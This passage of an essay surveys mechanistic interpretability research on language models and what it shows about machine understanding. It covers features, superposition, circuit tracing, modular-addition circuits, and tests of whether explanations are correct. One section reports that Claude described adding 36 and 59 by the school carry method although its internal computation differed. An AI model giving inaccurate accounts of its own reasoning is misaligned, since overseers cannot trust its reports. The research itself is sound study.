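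Freeborn suggests that neural networks often have a "fractured" understanding, made up of many locally reliable pieces rather than a few general principles. This would explain uneven results, though Freeborn leaves language models for separate treatment. Uneven results could also arise because, as Queloz and Beckmann point out, a model can contain a sound procedure and still give a bad answer when other processes override it. The mistakes could look the same in both cases.

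### What behaviour can establish

On an ability-based account, tests are direct evidence of understanding. They can show what a model can do, how reliably, and over what range of cases. If understanding haiku means being able to define, recognise and write them, then a model that does all three reliably understands haiku. But tests can't determine whether these are the right abilities, or how many mistakes are too many. We are also always extrapolating when we claim that a model will do as well on the next case.

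On a model-based account, the same results are indirect evidence about internal structure, and they can often rule structures out. LOOK-UP, the table of measured falls, has no answer for a time between its entries, so a machine that gives a correct one is not that table. It is harder to show which structure a machine has. A network that fits ellipses and one that calculates forces can predict the same next position for a lone planet. Adding a second planet heavy enough to pull the first off its ellipse could distinguish the two networks, but a network that failed this test might still calculate forces correctly in simpler cases. To find out whether it does, researchers have to examine its activations.

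## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can record every number a network computes as it produces an answer, so in principle they can tell a network that fits ellipses from one that calculates forces. But the record contains thousands of numbers for each token at each layer, and nobody can interpret them directly. Most of the work is finding which combinations of these numbers represent something, and then checking that the network uses them.

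### The running state and its features

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the list through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

state after the layer = state before it + what the layer computed.

Researchers call this running state the residual stream. The layers contain attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, so the state for "bank" can include clues to its meaning from "mud" and "fish" a few words before. MLPs are blocks of neurons that work on one token's state at a time. The network turns the state after the last layer into a score for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

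Queloz and Beckmann compare this arrangement to a jury room where new jurors arrive every morning, read the notes earlier jurors left on a table, and add their own. Some jurors are experts, while others judge witnesses by their manner. No one is in charge, but the jury has to deliver one verdict at the end.

A single number in the state rarely represents a recognisable property. The leading hypothesis is that properties correspond to directions, which are particular weighted combinations of the numbers. Suppose the state had only two numbers and the direction for "furry" was (0.6, 0.8). A state of (3, 1) would then score 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 for furriness, and a state of (1, −1) would score −0.2. Researchers call such a direction a feature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, because researchers can't see either directly and posit both to explain what they do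 see.

A state of N numbers has room for only N directions at right angles to one another, but a language model needs to represent far more than N features. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a proposed solution called superposition, in which the network uses directions that are only nearly at right angles. The number of such directions grows exponentially with N, but the features interfere with one another. If two directions are 80° apart, turning one feature fully on also makes the other appear to be on at a strength of cos 80°, or 0.17. At 88°, the strength is only 0.03. The network can tolerate this interference because few features matter at once (a text about the Eiffel Tower rarely involves quantum physics) and because its neurons can cut off weak signals. Superposition is still a working hypothesis, but it would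 explain why a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things.

To separate the overlapping features, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It is trained to represent the model's activations with a much larger set of units and to reconstruct the original activations from them, with a penalty that keeps only a few units active at a time. Often, though not always, a unit responds to one recognisable thing. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and found a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to photographs of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and it reached its highest values only when the input depicted or described the bridge.

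### Decoding information and testing whether the model uses it

A simpler way to look for information is to train a probe, a small formula that predicts some property from the activations. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to recover gravitational forces from their orbit networks. A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations, but the rest of the network might not use it. Beckmann and Queloz also argue, on the sceptic's behalf, that anything that predicts data efficiently will contain quantities that correlate with whatever produced the data. Finding a correlate of the bridge therefore does not yet show that the model has anything like a concept of it.

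Some newer tools do not need a separate probe for each property. Anthropic's Jacobian lens measures how small changes to a middle layer's state would affect what comes later, and averages this over many positions in many texts. It then uses the average to translate a state into a list of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations, fits each group separately and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, which they present as early results, this version found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did.

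To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers can remove a feature (ablation), strengthen it (steering), or copy part of the model's internal state from a run on one prompt into a run on another (patching). They then compare the new output with what their explanation predicts. These interventions are an experimental way to answer Woodward's question, "what if things had been different?"

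Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum. Claude then steered every conversation to the bridge, and when someone asked about its physical form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The experiment shows that the feature can affect what the model writes. It is weaker evidence of what the feature usually does, because ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation.

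### Adding on a circle

The clearest case of a complete mechanism comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, that is, to add them and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and only much later began to get nearly all the others right, a change known as grokking.

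The method it had learned is easier to follow with modulus 12, as on a clock. Each number has a position on a circle, at 30° per step, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. To add 8 and 7, the method adds their angles, which gives 450°, or one full turn plus 90°, the position of 3. This is correct, since 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3.

The network does not store angles. It stores the cosine and sine of each, and combines them by multiplication. With w for the size of a step,

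cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

For 8 and 7 the first line gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. A point with cosine 0 and sine 1 is at 90°, as it should be. The network then gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc),

which is highest, at 1, when c is the correct remainder.

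But the wrong answers next to the correct one score almost as well. On the clock, 2 and 4 both score cos 30°, or 0.87. The network solves this by using several circles with different step sizes and adding up the scores. With a second circle with 150° steps, the scores for 8 + 7 are as follows.

| Answer c | Circle with 30° steps | Circle with 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
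| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The second circle also gives high scores to two wrong answers, 8 and 10, but the first circle gives them low scores. Adding the two circles' scores widens the gap between the correct answer and the best wrong one from 0.13 to 1. With modulus 113, a single circle separates the answers much less well, because the closest wrong answer scores 0.998 and the correct one scores 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, whose steps were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360°/113. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

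*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of circles needed for a comfortable gap grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Squaring the modulus, from 113 to 12,769, would roughly double the number of circles needed. Networks can learn to use a single circle but rarely do.

Nanda and colleagues checked their account by editing the network. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula that involved just one of the circles. When the researchers replaced these neurons' outputs with the formulas' values, accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five circles from the final scores made the network much worse, and removing everything except the five made it better, cutting the loss by 70%. Their account covered nearly everything the network does, but the network performs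 only one task, and working out how it does so took a lot of manual effort.

### One adder for months, weekdays and sums

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, represents the months on a circle when it reads the name of one. But Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that it answers "What month is six months after August?" with ordinary addition. It works out 6 + 8 = 14 and then turns 14 into February, instead of moving six places around the circle.

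They first used patching to find where the addition happens. They ran the model on "six months after October", copied the part of the state that held the month into a run on "two months after April", and checked whether the answer became December. Patching just before the MLP in layer 18 worked more than 95% of the time. Just after the MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, which suggests that the MLP had already combined the two inputs. The same thing happened there for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

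Next they patched between tasks. Copying the relevant part of the state from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February, and copying it from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum tended to make it answer 14. Over 60% of these patches from months into sums gave the predicted total, counting answers that were too high by a hundred, such as 114, and none made the model name a month. For questions that Llama had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October" (where the total is 30), the patch still produced the correct total in 63% of cases. So Llama often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

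The model also uses circles for sums, but these have 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions, which suit decimal numbers. On the circle of 10, the number 14 is in the same place as 4 and 24. The circle of 100 separates these but puts 14 very close to 13 and 15. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the circles on plain sums alone, then used them to steer the model's answers to questions about months. For "four months after March", changing the internal total from 7 to 6 should turn July into June, and such changes generally had the predicted effect. But they had to make the changes ten times as strong as the natural signal, so something other than the circles may also help determine the answer.

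Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the block, perform most of this computation. When the researchers switched them off, accuracy on plain sums fell from 95% to 24%. When they instead switched off all the other neurons in the block, it fell only to 86%. Two of the 28 track whether the total is odd or even, and switching off these two moved probability from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers. The researchers found all this in single neurons, which fits Cammarata's hypothesis that individual neurons are easier to understand than researchers had feared.

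A person who learns to add and then uses addition for calendars, clocks and shopping shows some understanding of what these have in common, and the shared block looks like a small version of this. Yet Llama could not do the same calculations when they were written explicitly as arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24. Feucht and colleagues also did not study how Llama converts 14 into February, or whether it uses the same neurons for questions such as "four months before July".

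### Tracing a single answer

Nanda and colleagues and Feucht and colleagues each chose a task because it was likely to have a neat solution. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that researchers at Anthropic use for arbitrary prompts. They draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others in producing one output.

They begin by training a replacement for the model's MLPs. It has to produce nearly the same outputs as the originals while using few features at a time, around a hundred per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, the largest replacement had 30 million features to choose from. For a given prompt, they then copy the attention patterns from the original model and add correction terms for whatever the replacement gets wrong. With these in place, the activity of each feature is a sum of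 contributions from earlier ones (provided the sum passes a threshold), and each contribution is

strength of the earlier feature × weight of the connection.

If a feature for pregnancy had a strength of 4 and its connection to a feature for some disease had a weight of 0.5, it would contribute 2 to the disease feature. Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections, so the researchers prune the graph. This typically removes nine tenths of the features and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. They then label and group the remaining features by hand and test the resulting explanation by intervening on the original model.

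Because the attention patterns are copied, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. The correction terms also hide a large gap between the replacement and the original model. Without them, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only half the time, on a test that excluded the easiest tokens. Researchers therefore check the graph by intervening on the model itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state that Dallas is in with "Austin". The graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step does affect the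 answer.

Lindsey and colleagues also applied the method to a medical question. They asked Claude which one other symptom to check for in a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. Claude's most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that involves high blood pressure. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but the graph contained features for it. The pregnancy contributed most to these features, and the blood pressure contributed second most. The preeclampsia features in turn activated features for the two symptoms. A weaker set of features represented disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts.

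When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the preeclampsia features, activity in the features for its symptoms fell, and the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a sign of gallbladder trouble. The model had switched to the second diagnosis in its graph. This is good evidence against the idea that it had simply linked words in the question to words in the answer.

It is weaker evidence that the model understands the disease. The same features also respond to texts about preeclampsia, so in the middle step the model might only be recognising a topic and naming something that texts on the topic often mention. The case was also a textbook one. In another case, about a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. The question is sensible because it helps to distinguish two kinds of heart trouble, but Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the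 graph whether the model had chosen it for that reason.

Their graph for 36 + 59 also has two main paths. One estimates that the total is near 92. The other uses only the last digits and a memorised table, in which 6 plus 9 gives a last digit of 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The graph indicates that this model does not carry the one, which its answer alone could not have shown.

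The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text with no plus sign, such as a list of references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959, so the model correctly predicted that volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Because the model uses the same table for journal volumes and written sums, the table is more than a set of remembered sums.

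Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It said that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the school method, but the graph for the longer conversation contained the same estimate and table as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately, under pressure to get sums right. People sometimes add 60, take away 1 and then write out the school method for the teacher, but they can usually say what they really did, which Claude apparently could not do.

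### Three philosophical readings

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as seeing connections and sort the findings into three tiers. A model has conceptual understanding when a single feature unites many appearances of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. It has state-of-the-world understanding when its features are connected correctly, so that the Michael Jordan feature activates the basketball feature, and when it keeps track as the facts change. It has principled understanding when a compact circuit replaces many separate facts with a rule. Their paradigm example is the modular-addition network. In this scheme, the preeclampsia graph is mostly evidence of state-of-the-world understanding.

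To rule out mere correlates, Beckmann and Queloz require that a feature help cause the relevant behaviour in a way that explains why the behaviour succeeds. Some philosophers add that it must be possible to misapply a concept. Beckmann and Queloz think models can meet this condition too, because training keeps a feature for what it contributes to correct predictions, much as natural selection keeps a heart for pumping. On their view, that contribution sets a standard for using the feature correctly, which Claude fails to meet when it calls itself a bridge.

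Freeborn proposes criteria for understanding that apply to any kind of system. A system understands some property of a target if it has an internal model that captures real regularities in the target, stable "bridge principles" connect the model's states to the target's, and the model produces reliable predictions. A regularity is real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance. The modular-addition network meets these criteria. The circles are its internal model, the fixed matching of numbers to angles is the bridge, and its predictions are nearly always correct. Freeborn intends the account to be thin, and the falling-body formula EQUATION also meets the criteria.

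Freeborn's claim that such understanding is usually "fractured" comes from how networks fit curves. The commonest kind of artificial neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so a network of them joins flat pieces together. Two such neurons can imitate the rule "square the number" for inputs between 0 and 2:

f(x) = max(0, x) + 2 × max(0, x − 1).

This gives exactly 0, 1 and 4 for inputs of 0, 1 and 2. For 1.5 it gives 2.5 instead of 2.25, and for 10 it gives 28 instead of 100. Each piece is reliable in its own range, but nothing in the formula corresponds to squaring. Freeborn argues that deep networks often represent their subjects this way, with variables that do not match the natural ones. The circles of the modular-addition network are an exception, since they match the structure of the problem and one procedure covers every pair. For language models, Freeborn separates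 the question of whether they understand language from the question of whether this gives them any understanding of the world.

Queloz and Beckmann dislike the word "fractured" because it suggests that something whole has broken. In their later account, a language model combines many mechanisms of uneven quality, and this can be a strength. On its own, the rough estimate of 92 would be a poor way to add, but together with the table of last digits it gives the exact answer. They therefore warn against concluding that a model does not understand a task because one of the mechanisms it uses is a crude shortcut.

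They also warn that a model can fail even when it contains a sound mechanism. The mechanism may stay inactive, receive a garbled version of the problem, be outweighed by worse mechanisms, or lack the computing steps to finish. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the turns that taxis made through Manhattan and concluded from its mistakes that it had not recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and André Freitas later found an accurate map in its activations. The errors came from the part that marks the taxi's location, which was too weak on unusually long trips and detours. Daking Rai and colleagues found that some models failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms overrode reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

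Good performance can also be misleading. Leon Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and it did so reliably. But in the training data, some actors' names appeared in positive reviews and others in negative ones, and the network was relying on the names. Swapping one name for another often reversed its classification.

Examiners infer from a person's good explanation of something that the person can apply it. That inference fails if separate mechanisms produce a model's explanations and its actions, and the 36 + 59 case shows why it is risky with Claude. Queloz and Beckmann also interpret GPT-4o's failure to write the ABAB rhyme it had just defined as a sign of separate mechanisms. Mancoridis and colleagues see an illusion of understanding in this failure, whereas Queloz and Beckmann think some of the machinery for rhyme may be sound but fail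 to control the writing.

Someone could excuse any failure by claiming that the model has a hidden mechanism, just as they could by appealing to performance. The taxi and parentheses cases avoid this problem because researchers found the mechanism, and in the parentheses case they also showed that strengthening it removed the errors. Nobody has done either for GPT-4o's rhymes, and Queloz and Beckmann accept that we cannot decide between the two readings from its answers alone. They distinguish the depth of a model's understanding (how accurate and general its machinery is) from its hold (how reliably that machinery controls what the model does), and someone who has to rely on the model needs both.

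### How much the findings can support

Someone who thinks that understanding consists of having the right internal structure can treat a well-tested circuit as direct evidence of understanding. But Searle could reply that if the circle method were written in the rule books, the person in the room would multiply cosines without knowing that the symbols stood for numbers. Someone who believes that understanding requires experience will point out that a circuit diagram shows no sign of experience. On an ability-based account, understanding depends on what the model can do, and the circuit is useful mainly for predicting where the model will fail.

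The modular-addition network shows that a model can learn the right structure and still miss a lot. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4, and discovers the circular order from the table of answers. But if the symbols had stood for 113 seats arranged in a circle, the training and the resulting network would have been identical. A referentialist will say that the network has grasped a structure without knowing what the structure belongs to. Language models are in a better position because their features connect to far more; the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, responds to photographs of the bridge.

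Block said that intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies, but he didn't say what to look for. The circuits provide some examples of what his "richness" of processing could mean, since they reuse one procedure for many inputs, build intermediate results and combine partial evidence. They also disprove the general claim that training on prediction can produce only surface statistics, because one well-tested counterexample is enough to refute it.

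A general claim in the other direction needs much more evidence. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the cases they published are successes, and that even these capture a small fraction of what the model does. The other prompts may involve messier mechanisms, so the published cases could make the model look tidier than it is. Feucht and colleagues likewise do not assume that other models add the way Llama does.

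Queloz and Beckmann reply that we can judge a model's understanding of one task without a complete account of the model. Small models show that transformers can form sound mechanisms, and in a larger model we can look for evidence about the specific task. This is reasonable for addition, where a circuit that handles one pair of numbers will probably handle the next. Medical knowledge is different, because a model's connection between preeclampsia and visual disturbances doesn't help it with another disease. A doctor who asks the model about a puzzling patient would need a trace of how it produced that particular answer.

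## Tests of whether explanations of a model are correct

A doctor with a trace of how a model reached its diagnosis would still need to know whether the trace was right, because a wrong explanation can be just as convincing as a correct one. Claude, for example, said it had added 36 and 59 using the method taught in school, but it had computed the sum differently. Wrong explanations can mislead researchers too, so they have tested their methods on a system whose workings they already knew, on networks that had learned nothing, and on networks small enough that they could list every explanation that fits.

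### A chip that engineers already understand

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied popular neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I. They used a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors, so they could record or remove any of them. They treated the start-up of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

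Electrical engineering students learn a good explanation of such a chip, but none of the methods recovered it. In this explanation, the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic. Each of these parts consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors.

| Method | What it returned | What it missed |
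|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their wiring | Several "types", such as transistors that hold a state | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups do not reveal how it computes |
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals did nothing, 1,560 stopped every game, and some of the others stopped only one game | The transistors do general jobs such as addition, and none is specialised for a game |
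| Compare a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relationship for a few transistors | These transistors do not directly control brightness |
| Measure correlations between pairs | Very weak correlations, as if the transistors were independent | Activity across many transistors was strongly coordinated |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that resemble those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
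| Test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | The accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the processor uses these signals to carry out instructions |

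Most of these results are true, but they can easily lead to false conclusions, such as that the chip contains a Donkey Kong transistor. Removing parts is also a standard method for studying neural networks, so the second row is a direct warning to people who study language models.

Jonas and Kording attribute part of the failure to the behaviours they chose. Starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and they think removing parts would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. The studies of modular addition and of Llama's arithmetic examined behaviours closer to this. Their tests were also stronger because they checked specific predictions about the effect of a change, whereas removing a part shows only that a behaviour depends on it.

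### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The usual analysis found parts of its brain where the measured activity was related to the photographs. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. If someone tests 1,000 volumes and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, about 50 will pass even if none responds to the photographs.

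*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from research on neural networks. Probes, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such a network has the architecture of a trained one but has learned nothing, so an explanation of what it learned must be wrong.

The paper turns this embarrassment into a test. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to a number B of random copies, and give each result a score, such as the accuracy of a probe. They then calculate

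p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If none of 100 random copies matches the trained network's score, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 30 of them do, p is about 0.31, and the score is poor evidence that training produced what the method is supposed to have found.

One of the paper's examples uses BERT, an early language model. Probes trained on BERT's activations could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance at every layer, but no layer did significantly better than 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still gives each word its own consistent set of numbers, so a probe can learn that the numbers for "awful" go with bad reviews even if the network has learned nothing about sentiment. BERT's later layers did score higher than the random ones, so it may still represent sentiment, but this probe could not establish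 that.

In another example, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open language model. Probes on the numbers that the model assigns to each token before its first layer already reached an R² of about 0.45. When the researchers kept these numbers but randomised all the layers, R² fell to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the randomised ones. The trained layers therefore contribute some geographic information, but much of what the probe finds there was already present before the first layer.

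In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders, training them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. A language model then described an autoencoder unit after reading examples of text that activated it. Using only that description, the language model had to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the unit. Researchers often treat a high score as a sign that an autoencoder has found real features.

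For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores dropped to near chance only in a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared. In the smallest models, the trained version scored more clearly above the random one. Earlier work on a one-layer transformer had also found a difference, so the score can sometimes distinguish trained models from random ones.

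The descriptions of the random networks' units were often correct, but they gave no sign of learned computation. If a unit responds only to the word "Tuesday", for example, describing it that way is accurate even though the network is random. Heap and colleagues found that units in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while units in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responds to photographs and to text in several languages, is therefore unlike the units in their random networks, but a high score for its description would not have shown this.

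### Several explanations that pass the same test

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if two different values of it can never produce the same data. In symbols,

if θ ≠ θ′, then P(θ) ≠ P(θ′),

where P(θ) is the distribution of data that the value θ produces. The network with two weights in a row fails this condition, because many pairs of weights give the same outputs. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes a fixed set of tests.

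Explanations of a network can fail to be identifiable even though researchers can read its weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the network outputs 1 if either node is 1. To test a proposed circuit, a researcher switches off every node outside it and checks whether the output stays the same.

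| Situation | Whole network | Circuit with A only | Circuit with B only | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits perform perfectly on ordinary inputs. Choosing the smallest doesn't settle which is correct, because the first two are the same size. Researchers can tell that the network uses both only by intervening on single nodes.

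The paper generalises this by scoring an explanation e on a chosen set of questions about the network:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e predicts).

Here D measures how far apart two answers are. Suppose X is 0 or 1 equally often and there are three equally weighted questions: what the output is normally, with A forced to 1, and with B forced to 1. The circuit with only A is wrong about the third question half the time, so its error is 1/6. Only the circuit with both nodes has an error of 0. If the only question is about the normal output, three circuits tie at 0. Adding questions can break such ties, but it can't reduce a nonzero error to 0.

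Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit a trained network equally well. They used networks small enough to try every circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

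In this network, 85 different circuits reproduced XOR perfectly. Each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for 45,543 explanations in all. Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the steps of the algorithm would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So this kind of intervention, though stricter than looking at outputs, did not settle which algorithm the network used.

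Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, probably because fewer neurons were free.

These counts exaggerate the problem in two ways. XOR has only four input combinations, so a circuit can pass without doing much, and two circuits that differ by one unimportant connection count as two explanations. A language model handles far more varied inputs, but it also has far more parts to combine. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in just the last layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

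### Repeated searches in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for multiple circuits in GPT-2. The model's main task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where it should prefer "Mary" to "John". They described the model as a graph with about 32,500 connections between components and trained a search to find a small set of connections that could do the task with all the others switched off. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections it had already found.

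Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, got every test sentence right but shared only 96 connections. After 20 searches, the circuits' average accuracy was 99.6%, but only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Even without the penalty, when 20 searches began from different random starting points, only 20 connections appeared in every circuit. The circuits still shared many components and differed mostly in the connections between them.

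Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has many distinct mechanisms for the task, but some of their own results make this less clear. When they switched off the first circuit and left the rest of the model on, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still on. If the second circuit were fully independent, it should have kept working. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or other parts of the model interfere with the second circuit when they are active.

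Chen, Jin and colleagues also found a chain of three connections that gets 86.7% of the sentences right by itself. Removing any one of the three from the full model hardly changed its accuracy, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Searches that had to avoid all three found a good circuit only when the researchers treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. They stress that no single connection is indispensable, which is true, but the three together are nearly indispensable for the task as researchers usually define it.

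A search that can switch 32,500 connections on or off has so much freedom that it might assemble a circuit that works in isolation but that the model doesn't rely on when the whole network is running. Applying the same search to a GPT-2 with random weights would show how much of the search's success comes from this freedom.

Their theorem gives conditions under which two circuits with little overlap must both preserve a model's answers. It assumes that each connection contributes separately to the final scores and that these contributions add up, so circuits with nearly equal totals give nearly equal scores. It also assumes that the model's top answer always outscores every other answer by at least some margin γ. If pruning changes every score by less than γ/2, the top answer cannot change. For example, if "Mary" scores 5 and "John" scores 3, the margin is 2, and changes smaller than 1 cannot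 put "John" ahead.

The theorem assumes that two such sets of connections exist. Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that they do, using the pigeonhole principle. If there are more sets of connections than ranges of possible scores, at least two sets must fall in the same range and so have almost the same effect.

The paper does not check whether GPT-2 meets this condition, and a rough calculation suggests that it is hard to meet. In the proof's simplified model, each of GPT-2's 12 layers has 13 connections, one for each attention head and one for the MLP, which gives 156 connections and about 10^47 possible sets. But if each of just 50 prompts has one score with ten possible ranges, there are 10^50 pigeonholes, more than enough for every set to have its own. The graph in the experiments is much finer and has many more sets, but the proof also requires the two sets to have little overlap, which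 makes the condition harder to meet. The theorem therefore explains how multiple circuits could arise, while the evidence that they do comes from the searches.

One comparison between search methods fits the idea that fewer explanations pass a more demanding test. The two least similar circuits overlapped by 6% when the search only required circuits to favour the right name, and by 34% when it required them to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

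### Different circuits for one mechanism

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) interpret a similar result differently in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, even though Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers. They gave Pythia models a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some other words, and then A B C again, and should produce D. They varied how common the words were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five models.

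The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and looked different, but connections that appeared only in the circuits for one group of words also helped with the other groups. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even when the words were equally common, repeated searches gave different circuits that did the same thing. The differences between the circuits therefore don't show that the models handle rare words in a special way.

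A test that finds no difference might be unable to detect one. To check for this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue. In six of these models, they confirmed that copying and recall used different components, and their tests then detected the difference. The tests could still have missed very small differences in the Pythia models, or differences in the features inside a component.

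They also found that a common way of testing circuits hides much of the problem. Many researchers keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections, even those the search rejected. Keeping these connections raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

Both papers conclude that one search does not find the only circuit for a task, but they disagree about whether different circuits are different mechanisms. Chen, Jin and colleagues deliberately made their circuits differ and looked for connections present in all 20. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for connections present in most circuits and checked whether the remaining connections did anything special. The second approach suits the question better, because circuits can differ in ways that don't affect the computation. But that study covered only copying and, on a smaller scale, subject–verb agreement,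 so it doesn't show that GPT-2 has only one mechanism for choosing between names.

### When several explanations are a defect

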